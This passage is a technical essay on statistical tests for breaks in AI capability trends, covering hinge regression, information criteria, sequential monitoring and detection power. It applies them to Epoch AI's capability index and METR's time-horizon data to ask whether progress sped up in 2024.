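Analysts have proposed two breaks in recent AI progress, one in 2024 and one in late 2025, and a test that allows for only one break may confuse the two. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to any number of breaks by choosing the set of dates that gives the lowest total RSS.

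Trying every combination of breaks quickly becomes impractical. In a series of 40 observations, five breaks can fall in 575,757 different ways. But all these combinations are made up of the same 820 possible segments, each running from one observation to another. Bai and Perron's procedure calculates the RSS of each segment once. It then uses dynamic programming to find the best division of the first few observations and extend it to a few more at a time until it covers the whole series.

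More breaks always lower the RSS, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Perron test no break against one, then one against two, and continue until another break no longer improves the fit significantly. The analyst can also search for breaks one at a time. In a long series with two breaks, fitting one break will locate one of them, and the analyst can then split the series there and test each part. Someone who only wants to forecast can test just the most recent part after each split and stop when the test finds no further break.

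Each added break means estimating more coefficients from the same data. Three separate lines have six coefficients, which would leave two degrees of freedom in the eight-score example and only 11 even with Epoch AI's 17 frontier points. These counts make no allowance for having searched for the two break dates.

### Two segments that meet

The Chow test lets the second line start anywhere, so it responds to a jump in level as well as to a change in slope. Hinge regression allows only the latter, by forcing the two lines to meet:

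y = α + βt + δ · max(t − z, 0)

Here t is time, z is the break date, and δ is the change in slope. The last term is zero before z, so the slope is β before the break and β + δ after it. *Polynomial-Time Solvability of the Multi-Dimensional Slope Change Problem* (Narula and Dey, 2026) requires at least two observations on each side of the break, since one point does not determine a slope.

Analysts usually try many values of z and keep the one with the lowest RSS. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values for its fit to the 2024 acceleration. For the eight scores above, the best hinge is at 4.95, just before the fifth model, with slopes of 4.2 and 8.2 and an RSS of 1.6. The two separate lines already met at that point, so forcing them to meet did not raise the RSS.

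The constraint is useful if progress is continuous, but it is misleading when the level jumps, as in the earlier example of 100, 110, 120, 130, 150, 160, 170. The best-fitting hinge has a slope of 10 that rises to 13 at the third value, a 30% speed-up. The slope is actually 10 both before and after the jump, which comes later, between the fourth and fifth values.

Hinges also suit disaggregated indicators, because several series can share one break date. Narula and Dey's method fits a common date to many series and can limit how many change slope. For each date, it selects the series whose RSS falls most when their slopes can change. An analyst could use this to look for a month in which progress sped up in coding and mathematics but not in vision. The method finds the best-fitting date and series but doesn't test whether the break is significant, and such a test would have to account for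 the search over both.

### Penalties and forecasts

Some analysts compare models by a score instead of a test. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

In both AIC and BIC, n is the number of observations, k is the number of fitted values, and a lower score is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with k. A single line has k = 2, while a hinge has k = 4 because the break date is also a fitted value. With eight or more observations, ln n exceeds 2, so BIC penalises each additional fitted value more heavily than AIC does.

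Another approach is to hide the latest data, fit each model to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden part best. An overly flexible model tends to predict badly because it has fitted noise that does not recur. The table shows all three criteria for both versions of the eight scores, and includes a quadratic, which is a smooth curve with k = 3. The forecast error is the root mean square error, in points, on the last two scores when each model is fitted to the first six.

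| Model | AIC, small scatter | BIC, small scatter | Forecast error, small scatter | AIC, large scatter | BIC, large scatter | Forecast error, large scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 17.5 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 5.6 |
| Quadratic | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| Hinge | −4.9 | −4.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 9.5 |

With large scatter, the hinge scores better than the single line on both AIC and BIC, although the Chow test found no significant break. The advantage is slight, since a difference of 1.7 in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(1.7/2), or about 2.3 to 1. AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little in short series. A common correction adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1), which raises the hinge's AIC by 13.3 points and the line's by only 2.4, so the line then scores better.

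In the noisy series, AIC and BIC favor the hinge, but its forecasts are much worse than the line's. The hinge is fitted to only six scores, and because the sixth happens to be high, it bends sharply towards that score and overshoots both of the next two by more than 9 points. A model with the right shape can still forecast badly when there is too little data to estimate it.

A single cut-off date makes such a comparison depend on luck. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces this problem with an expanding window. It fits each of eight candidate curves to an initial set of at least four or five observations, uses them to predict all the later ones, then adds one observation to the set and repeats the process. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, so they could not pick a horizon that favoured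 a particular curve. They also checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve performed best.

### Watching a series as it grows

All of these methods test a series once, but forecasters who follow AI progress look at the chart again each time a new model arrives, which happens every few weeks.

With a single new observation, Chow's test amounts to checking whether the observation falls inside a prediction interval. After five scores in the low-scatter series, the line predicts 121.2 for the sixth, with a 95% interval from 118.8 to 123.6. The actual score of 126 is outside the interval, so the analyst would have a warning after one model. In the noisy series, the interval runs from 108.6 to 132.5, and the sixth score of 128.4 falls inside it, so there would be no warning.

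Each such check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If ten checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Successive tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the true figure is usually lower, but it still rises with every check. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, showed that someone who repeats a one-off test indefinitely will almost certainly report a break that never happened. They replaced the fixed critical value with a boundary that moves outwards over time, so that the chance of ever crossing it without a break stays at a chosen level such as 5%. This makes detection slower, because a real break has to push the series further before the test reports it.

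The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test of Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) checks a trend for a break by adding up forecast errors. Before each new score, the analyst refits the trend line to all earlier scores and forecasts the new one. The forecast error, scaled for the forecast's uncertainty, is then added to a running total. Random errors mostly cancel, but if the trend speeds up, one positive error follows another and the total climbs. In the low-scatter series, the total is −0.5 after the fifth score and then rises to 2.9, 6.1 and 10.7.

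The original CUSUM test, which is for a finished series, would still miss this break. It divides the total by the noise around a single line, here 2.7 points, which gives 4.0, below the 5% boundary of 7.0. That noise estimate is much too high because it includes the misfit caused by the break. A monitoring scheme can avoid this by estimating the noise from an earlier period assumed to be stable. The first five scores would give an estimate of 0.5 points.

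*Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examines whether the trend in Canadian labour productivity has slowed since 1990. The conclusions from repeated tests vary considerably from year to year, partly because statisticians revise the official data and partly because new observations change how a supposed break looks. The paper urges policymakers to be extremely cautious about claims of a slowdown. AI indices have both problems, since adding benchmarks or models to the ECI requires re-estimating earlier scores.

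### What no test settles

A significant result rejects the single straight line but doesn't establish that the trend broke, because a smoothly curving trend can also produce a significant result. Both series in the table above come from two straight lines with a sharp change of slope, yet the quadratic has the lowest forecast error in both. The hinge has the best AIC and BIC when scatter is small, but the quadratic does when scatter is large. The same difficulty arises with real data, where Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted its capability measures well.

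The choice between a hinge and a quadratic affects forecasts more than the fit. Extended by four half-years, the hinge for the low-scatter series reaches 174.6 points and the quadratic reaches 186.2. A forecaster who cannot choose between them could report both. More data would eventually separate them, because the hinge's slope is constant after the break while the quadratic keeps getting steeper.

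A test also can't distinguish a change in AI from a change in how people measure it. Suppose the laboratory in the example never sped up, but from the fifth model on, evaluators used a new set of tasks on which the same improvement earned about twice as many points. The eight scores could be the same as before, so F would still be 51.9. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found a significant break on one measure of the models' performance but none on another, though both measures came from the same runs.

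Checking whether the instrument caused an apparent break requires evidence from outside the series. Evaluators can run older models on the new tasks to see whether the old pace also looks faster on the new scale. They can also compare the series with one that shares none of its tasks or scoring rules. If both bend at about the same time, a fault in one instrument is less likely to be the explanation, though both bends could still have a shared cause, such as a change in how much computing power evaluators let the models use.

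## How large a break can the data reveal, and how soon?

Every test for a break needs data from after the break, so there is a delay before the test can detect it. Forecasters can estimate this detection delay in advance from the scatter of the scores and the pace of new releases. The estimate depends on the test's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a break of a given size when there is one.

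### The precision of a new slope

Suppose a capability index has risen at a known rate for years, and its slope changes on a known date. Afterwards m models set new records, evenly spaced over w years, and each score misses the new trend line by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. An analyst who fits a line to the new scores gets an estimate of the new slope. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

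σ / √Sxx, where Sxx = w²m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

Sxx is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. For the whole numbers from 1 to m, that sum is m(m² − 1)/12. Neighbouring releases are w/(m − 1) years apart, so multiplying that sum by the square of this gap gives Sxx.

With 12 record-setting models a year, there are six scores after six months. Sxx is then 0.25 × 6 × 7 / (12 × 5) = 0.175, and the standard error of the slope is 2.4σ points a year. After twelve months and twelve scores, the standard error falls to 0.92σ points a year.

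A test at the 5% level detects a change when the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. If the true change is exactly that large, the estimate passes the threshold half the time. For the estimate to pass 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With six months of data, the test can therefore detect a change of about 6.7σ points a year with 80% power, and with twelve months, one of about 2.6σ. The table applies this to an old trend of 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the ECI.

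| Months since break | New scores | Detectable change, σ = 1 | Speed-up factor | Detectable change, σ = 3 | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15.8 | 2.06 | 47.5 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 1.45 | 20.1 | 2.34 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.9 | 1.26 | 11.6 | 1.77 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.17 | 7.7 | 1.52 |
| 18 | 18 | 1.4 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 1.29 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 2.8 | 1.19 |

Both values of σ are realistic. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the 13 record-setting reasoning models since September 2024 scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The 17 frontier points since December 2021 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scatter around the two-line fit by about 3 points. The older models have fewer benchmark scores, which probably explains part of the difference.

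A doubling of the pace, from 15 to 30 points a year, takes just over three months to detect if σ is 1 and nearly eight months if σ is 3. A 50% increase takes about six months if σ is 1 and just over a year if σ is 3.

At a constant release rate, the smallest detectable change is roughly proportional to w to the power −1.5, where w is the window length, so doubling the window divides it by about 2.8. A window twice as long spreads the scores over twice the time, which halves the standard error, and contains twice as many scores, which divides it by another √2. Doubling the number of models released in the same window divides the standard error only by √2, so waiting longer helps more than having more releases.

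### Lines that meet

The calculation so far lets the new line start at any level. A hinge model forces the old and new lines to meet at the break, so only the new line's slope must be estimated, and the estimate is more precise. If the old line is known exactly, Σt² replaces Sxx, where t is the time since the break. For six scores over six months, this raises the sum from 0.175 to 0.55 and lowers the detectable change from 6.7σ to 3.8σ. After twelve months, the hinge lowers the detectable change from 2.6σ to 1.4σ.

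The gain depends on the level not jumping, because a jump would make the hinge too steep, as in the earlier example. With six scores over six months, a jump of 5 points would add almost 14 points a year to the estimated slope, so an unchanged pace of 15 points a year would seem to have nearly doubled.

### Why real delays are longer

Records arrive less often than once a month. The 13 in Epoch AI's September data span 21 months, or about seven a year, which raises the smallest change detectable after twelve months from 2.6σ to 3.2σ. Analysts can't make up the difference by interpolating between releases. Epoch AI sensibly prepared daily interpolated versions of its series to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress, but the interpolated days contain no new measurements, and counting them in m would make the standard error far too small.

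With so few models, σ is uncertain too. The table assumes that the analyst knows it from earlier data. Estimating it from six new scores alone would raise the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors.

The old slope is also an estimate, and its error adds to that of the new one. With twelve monthly scores on each side of the break, the detectable change is 3.6σ, compared with 2.6σ if the old slope were known exactly. Waiting longer doesn't reduce the error in the old slope, because new scores all fall after the break. In Epoch AI's series, only six of the 17 data points come before the estimated break, and the 90% interval for the earlier slope runs from 6 to 11 points a year.

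Analysts rarely know the break date in advance, and searching for it roughly doubles the threshold for the F statistic, as Andrews's corrected values show. Since F grows with the square of the change in slope, the smallest detectable change rises by about 30%. Epoch AI also searched only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its dates, so it could not have dated a break to the final months of its data, however large. The 90% interval for the date of the break it found spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

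Errors in a frontier series are not independent. A model that gets a lucky score sets a record, and slightly better models with less luck are then left out of the series. If each error carried over half of the one before, the standard error in a long series would be about 1.7 times as large as with independent errors.

Errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties have a similar effect, because they shift several models' scores at once. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the latest record-setter, is 6.4 points wide. That implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, more than the 1.2-point scatter around the trend. Neighbouring models probably share much of this error, so it does not show up as scatter, but it can still change the slope at the end of the trend line. If the newest benchmarks are easier than estimated, the newest models all score too high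 and the slope looks steeper than it is.

Measurement also gets less precise at the hard end of a test suite, where only a few tasks are difficult enough to be informative. The interval for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is 2.8 points wide, less than half the width of Claude Fable 5's. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150 points, so uncertainty grows with distance from that score.

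METR's time horizons show the effect more clearly. If the intervals given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours) are both 95% intervals, their standard deviations are about 0.44 and 0.95 doublings. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a possible 2024 change that Ho and colleagues cite from METR's work, detecting it with monthly scores would take about 11 months at the smaller standard deviation and 19 months at the larger. Both estimates are rough because, here too, errors shared by all models would not count as scatter.

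Finally, scores change after publication, and dates can too. In the first Epoch AI dataset, which ends in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points. By September 2026, both scores had been re-estimated and GPT-5.2 led by 0.3. Such a revision can change which models count as records. The earlier dataset also has a single Gemini 1.5 Pro entry, with 132.3 points and a date in May 2024, while the later one has two versions, with 127.2 points in May and 132.7 in September. If the 132.3 points belonged to the September version, the earlier series dated a record four months too early, and that wrong date is close to the series' estimated break.

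Time horizons can be revised in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed a METR finding that success curves with the same steepness for every AI predict held-out results better than METR's original separate curves. In their comparison, the shared-steepness curves did better on 11 of 12 measures. Switching to them would change the published horizons without any new test runs.

Epoch AI's prediction band for the next record-setting model allows for some of these problems. To compute it, Epoch re-estimates the index in 500 resampled datasets, fits a trend to each and adds the scatter around the line. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, a model exactly on the new line would have stayed inside the 90% band until about mid-November. The first warning would have come after five months, and only if a new record was set then and was on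 or above the new line.

### A simulated early-warning system

Ho and colleagues tested detection by simulation, which can include complications that the formula leaves out. They generated simulated models whose capability rose linearly with release date until a chosen point, such as the start of 2027, and faster afterwards. Benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate throughout. In their example, 600 models appeared at random dates over ten years, and the noise in capability had a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points.

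Each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5% and 95%. The detection method saw these scores but not the capabilities behind them. It worked in three steps:

1. Estimate all capabilities and difficulties from the scores, as for the real index.
2. Fit two line segments, mainly to the frontier models, with the break date chosen by the fit.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one, and report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

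When all models accelerated and noise was at its baseline level, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that accelerated had the second-largest effect, which was the 27% difference between universal and partial acceleration described earlier. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised Ho and colleagues.

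The slope formula implies that the delay grows with the noise to the power of two thirds, so an eightfold increase in noise should multiply the delay by 4, close to the simulated 4.1. It also implies that an eightfold acceleration should be detectable in about a quarter of the time that a doubling needs, because the change in slope is seven times as large. The simulation shows nothing like this. This may be because many of the early detections of a doubling were partly luck, with noise pushing the ratio over the threshold before the data could support a reliable estimate.

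The rate of false alarms fits that explanation. When Ho and colleagues simulated series with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. Their public summary is less careful, describing detection within two to three months as reliable without mentioning the false alarms.

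Other details make it hard to apply the two-to-three-month figure to real data. Apart from noise, every model in the simplest simulation is on the frontier trend, whereas most real models are well behind it. The printed formula adds noise to capabilities only before the break. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked the same way, its breaks were easier to detect than real ones. The settings also differ between the main text, which describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times with 25% or 100% of models speeding up, and the appendix, which lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and has 10% instead of 25% as the smaller share. Finally, all the simulated breaks are sudden. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be gradual, in which case the change would be smaller in its first months.

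### Why speed and false alarms come together

A slope estimated from a few months of data varies widely even when nothing has changed. A rule that reacts that quickly must accept weak evidence, which noise alone often produces. The next table shows this for an old trend of 15 points a year, σ = 3, monthly scores and a known break date. The alarm goes off when the estimated new slope exceeds the threshold. Each cell gives the probability of a false alarm if the slope is still 15, followed by the probability of detection if it has doubled to 30.

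| Alarm threshold (points a year) | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% / 72% | 24% / 92% | 4% / over 99% |
| 25 | 28% / 62% | 8% / 76% | under 1% / 96% |
| 30 | 19% / 50% | 2% / 50% | under 1% / 50% |

Changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed breaks. After three months, no threshold in the table gives both a low false-alarm rate and a good chance of detection. At a threshold of 25, waiting until month twelve lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the chance of detection.

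In the last row, the threshold equals the true new slope, so the estimate falls above it only half the time, and waiting doesn't raise the chance of detection in any single check. A threshold on the ratio of two slopes has the same problem when the true ratio equals the threshold. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on real data, they found a speed-up factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2, so the method reported no acceleration. A rule based on standard errors avoids this problem because its threshold moves closer to the old slope as the data accumulate.

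Ho and colleagues' method has two sources of false alarms that the table does not account for. It chooses the break date that fits best, which may leave only a few noisy points on one side, and it divides the later slope by an uncertain estimate of the earlier one. If that estimate is too low, the ratio is too high even when the later slope is accurate.

### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely a break was beforehand. Suppose that the pace doubles in 10% of observation periods and that the method detects 90% of these doublings. The 90% is an assumption, since Ho and colleagues report delays instead of a detection rate. In 1,000 periods, the method would detect 90 of the 100 doublings. At the average false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also raise false alarms in 342 of the other 900 periods. Only 90 of the 432 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises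 the probability of a doubling from 10% to 21%.

If the false-alarm rate were 14%, the probability that an alarm reflected a real break would be 42%. At a rate of 54%, it would be 16%. A real break would be as likely as a false alarm if the rate fell to 10%. The forecaster's prior probability matters at least as much. A forecaster who already gave a doubling a 50% chance would raise that to 70% after an alarm at the average false-alarm rate.

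An alarm that is probably false can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Retesting older models or checking a second series is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a doubling for a year. But a probability of 21% is too low to justify rebuilding a long-range forecast.

### What "no break found" is worth

A test can miss a change for lack of data, as the noisier of the two eight-score series showed. With σ = 3, monthly scores and a known break date, a test at the 5% level has only an 18% chance of detecting a lasting 50% speed-up, from 15 to 22.5 points a year, after six months. If the pace doubles, the chance is 14% after three months and 55% after six.

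Such a null result at six months should hardly change anyone's mind. If the probability of the 50% speed-up was 10% before the test, it is still about 9% afterwards. If the test had 80% power, the same result would lower it to 2%. Reports of "no acceleration" are therefore hard to interpret unless they state how large an acceleration the test could have detected.

A confidence interval for the new slope shows which changes of pace the data can rule out. Suppose the six new scores give an estimate of 17 points a year. With σ = 3, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 31. The old pace of 15 is well inside it, so the test finds no break, but the interval also includes a doubling to 30 and a fall to 5, a third of the old pace. After twelve months, the same estimate would have an interval from about 12 to 22, which excludes a doubling but not a 40% speed-up to 21.

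A break is also harder to detect when there is little data from before it. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, but warned that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which limited its power to detect a break.

Slowdowns are even harder to find in a frontier series, because a stalled frontier produces no new records. In Epoch AI's September data, none of the models released after 9 June set a record, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point of one in July. A slope test that uses only records would have had no new data all summer, whether progress had stopped or the next record was a few weeks away.

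## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, or did the measuring scales mislead?

The best-documented break in an AI trend is the one Epoch AI found in the ECI. The best-fitting two-segment line through the 17 frontier data points changes slope on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

Epoch AI resampled its data and repeated the fit to gauge the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the speed-up factor runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to a tripling of the pace.

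The hinge scores better than a single straight line on both information criteria. AIC falls from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch AI converts into evidence ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. In 2,000 resampled frontier series, the hinge had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. These shares probably overstate the support for the hinge, because drawing 17 points with replacement leaves only about 11 different ones. A hinge can fit fewer distinct points more easily, but both criteria are still calculated as if there were 17 observations.

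### How much 17 points can show

Epoch AI does not report the residual sums of squares, but they follow from the AIC values: 237 for the straight line and 138 for the hinge. The significance calculation below is based on those figures and was not published by Epoch AI.

Epoch AI chose 8 April by searching for the best date, so a standard F-test overstates the evidence for a break. That test treats the date as fixed in advance, so the hinge adds one coefficient to the line and F is (237 − 138) / (138 / 14) = 10.0. An unbroken trend would produce a value at least that high in about 0.7% of series. A rough correction for the search raises the probability to about 4%, so the break is only just significant at the 5% level. The correction assumes evenly spaced releases and independent errors, and the errors in a frontier series are probably not independent.

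Most of the scatter comes from the six records before the break, which account for 111 of the 138 in the hinge's residual sum of squares. The frontier gained 14.6 points in the 97 days between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in March 2022. It gained 7.2 points in the following year, up to GPT-4, and only 0.8 in the year after that, up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The slope of 8.3 points a year averages over these uneven gains.

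Epoch AI urges caution about scores for models from before 2023. It says leaving those models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but without them only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus come before the break.

Other shapes fit nearly as well as the hinge. The table's AIC values for the straight line and the hinge come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from refitting its 17 published points. The last column adds the correction for short series.

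| Shape | Residual sum of squares | AIC | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Hinge at 8 April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Separate lines before and after 12 September 2024 | 133 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

The correction lowers the evidence ratio for the hinge over the straight line from 13.5 to about 4. The hinge's advantage over the quadratic, which has no break date, is less than 2 to 1. The 17 points favour acceleration over a constant pace, but they provide little evidence about whether the pace changed at a particular date or gradually.

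The uncertain date of Gemini 1.5 Pro's score makes little difference to the result. If the score is dated to September 2024, the model no longer sets a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces it in the series. The best hinge moves to about May 2024, and the evidence for a break becomes slightly stronger.

### A forecast made in September 2024

Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. This does not independently confirm the other analysis, because both use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores.

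Ho and colleagues also extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, as a forecaster could have done at the time. The resulting forecasts were slightly below what models achieved over the next year. Every model that set a record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. They had deliberately picked a date just before the first reasoning model came out, so the test shows roughly the worst case for a trend forecaster.

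In a similar exercise with Epoch AI's 17 points, a line through the nine records before September 2024 predicts a score of 140 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The ten-point gap equals about eight months of progress at the faster pace. But the 95% prediction interval runs from 127 to 153, so the forecaster could not have declared a break from GPT-5's score alone.

METR's time horizons come from a different set of tasks, so they are a better check on the ECI. When Epoch AI fitted two segments to METR's series, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. The change is less than half as large as the ECI's and comes six months later. Epoch AI calls the two results consistent, which is fair given the wide intervals, but they could also reflect two different events.

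The curve-fitting mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March is too small to explain the acceleration. The correction lowered recent horizons by at most about a third of a doubling. In the values Epoch AI used, the longest horizon doubled about five times between November 2023 and November 2025. Lowering the final value by a third of a doubling reduces the growth rate over that period by about 6%.

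### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's first study compared the hinge only with a straight line. Its April 2026 follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, tested more curves and expanded the set of measures to four: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices of its own. One index combines results on individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock AIME, an American school competition. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

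The eight curves included a straight line, a line with at most one break, a quadratic, an exponential, a power law and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another, the "reasoning split", fitted one line to reasoning models and a second to all other models, and the lines did not have to meet. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted scores not used to fit it, using the expanding window described earlier.

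Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up relative to a straight line fitted to the data since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

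Testing on later data is better than comparing fits to the same points, but the reasoning split still benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. The split also uses a label for each model, which a curve based only on dates does not have. Its success shows that the label is useful for describing the period, but not that a forecaster in mid-2024 could have predicted the jump.

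On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, so progress there may have continued at the old rate.

The result could also reflect the low statistical power mentioned earlier. Suppose five models set records in the one year of data before reasoning models, with a scatter of 3 points around the trend line. The 95% interval for the early slope would then extend about 7 points a year in each direction. A speedup from 8 to 15 points a year at the break would be hard to distinguish from a constant pace.

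The three measures that sped up all lean towards mathematics and programming, fields that suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The mathematics index also overlaps with the ECI, since both include FrontierMath scores. The follow-up is therefore evidence of a speed-up in two fields that developers were trying hard to improve, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up elsewhere.

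### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The 90% interval for the break date ends on 19 August, which is also before the release. Taken literally, the estimate rules out reasoning models as the cause.

But a hinge bends too early when the level jumps, as in the earlier invented example. Fitting separate lines before and after o1-mini's release avoids this problem. With Epoch AI's 17 data points, the lines have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them in September 2024. This version fits slightly better than the April hinge, as the table shows, although choosing o1-mini's release as the dividing line also relied partly on hindsight. The April date depends on assuming that progress is continuous, so it is weak evidence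 against reasoning models as a cause.

There are nevertheless signs of an earlier change, as non-reasoning models were also improving quickly in 2024. In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The lower figure is an average over two very different years. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next twelve months, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

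*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the early break to a broader shift, in which laboratories invested more in reinforcement learning, improved the later stages of training and built better infrastructure. On this view, reasoning models were only the most visible product of the shift. The rise in non-reasoning scores fits that account, but it doesn't identify which of these changes was responsible. Epoch AI similarly notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Because these changes came so close together, the date of the break alone can't show which of them caused it. Changes in the computing power used for training are another possible cause, which the data on inputs can help to assess.

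Splitting the frontier by company suggests a less dramatic explanation for the timing. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset, and the rates are simple averages between the named models.

| Company | Models | Period | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | July 2023 – February 2024 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | February – October 2024 | 7.8 | 12 |
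| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – May 2024 | 2.6 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May – December 2024 | 13.9 | 23 |

Anthropic's models improved at nearly the same pace before and after April 2024. Their gains in 2023 did not show up in the frontier series because GPT-4 still had the highest score. OpenAI's models hardly improved for 14 months, then improved sharply with o1-mini and o1. The combined frontier began to rise when Anthropic caught up and kept rising when OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. A two-slope trend line fitted to it therefore changes slope between those two events, at a date when neither company's rate of progress clearly changed.

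These rates are rough, because the 90% interval for Claude 2 alone is about 10 points wide. Still, they weaken the argument that something unknown must have happened in April 2024.

A competing account explains the whole period as a shift from one source of progress to another. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits one S-curve to the abilities of base models, which have not been trained to reason at length, and another to the gains from reasoning. The base-model curve reaches its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview's release. In the paper's projection, reasoning then supplies most of the growth until it also slows, and total capability plateaus in the near future.

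A steady or accelerating total can combine a fading component with a new one, but the evidence for the two curves is weak. The comparison with METR's exponential rests on how closely each curve fits the data used to estimate it, which favours flexible curves, and few models were available. The predicted plateau has also not appeared so far. The record-setting models in Epoch AI's data improved along a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, at more than twice the pace of the earlier non-reasoning models. This sustained pace is also evidence that the 2024 change was more than a one-off jump.

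### Smooth curves in METR's data

Choosing between a break and a smooth curve is no easier with METR's task results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) re-analyses them with a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and lets AI models' ability over time follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches a time horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, and the quadratic between mid-2028 and early 2032.

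That comparison is weak evidence about 2024 itself, because the main dataset begins around the time of the suspected break. When Moss added METR's older results, the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly. But he did not fit a line with a break, so he has only observed the kink on a chart. Someone replying from METR's side guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole range from 2019.

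### Uneven difficulty in METR's tasks

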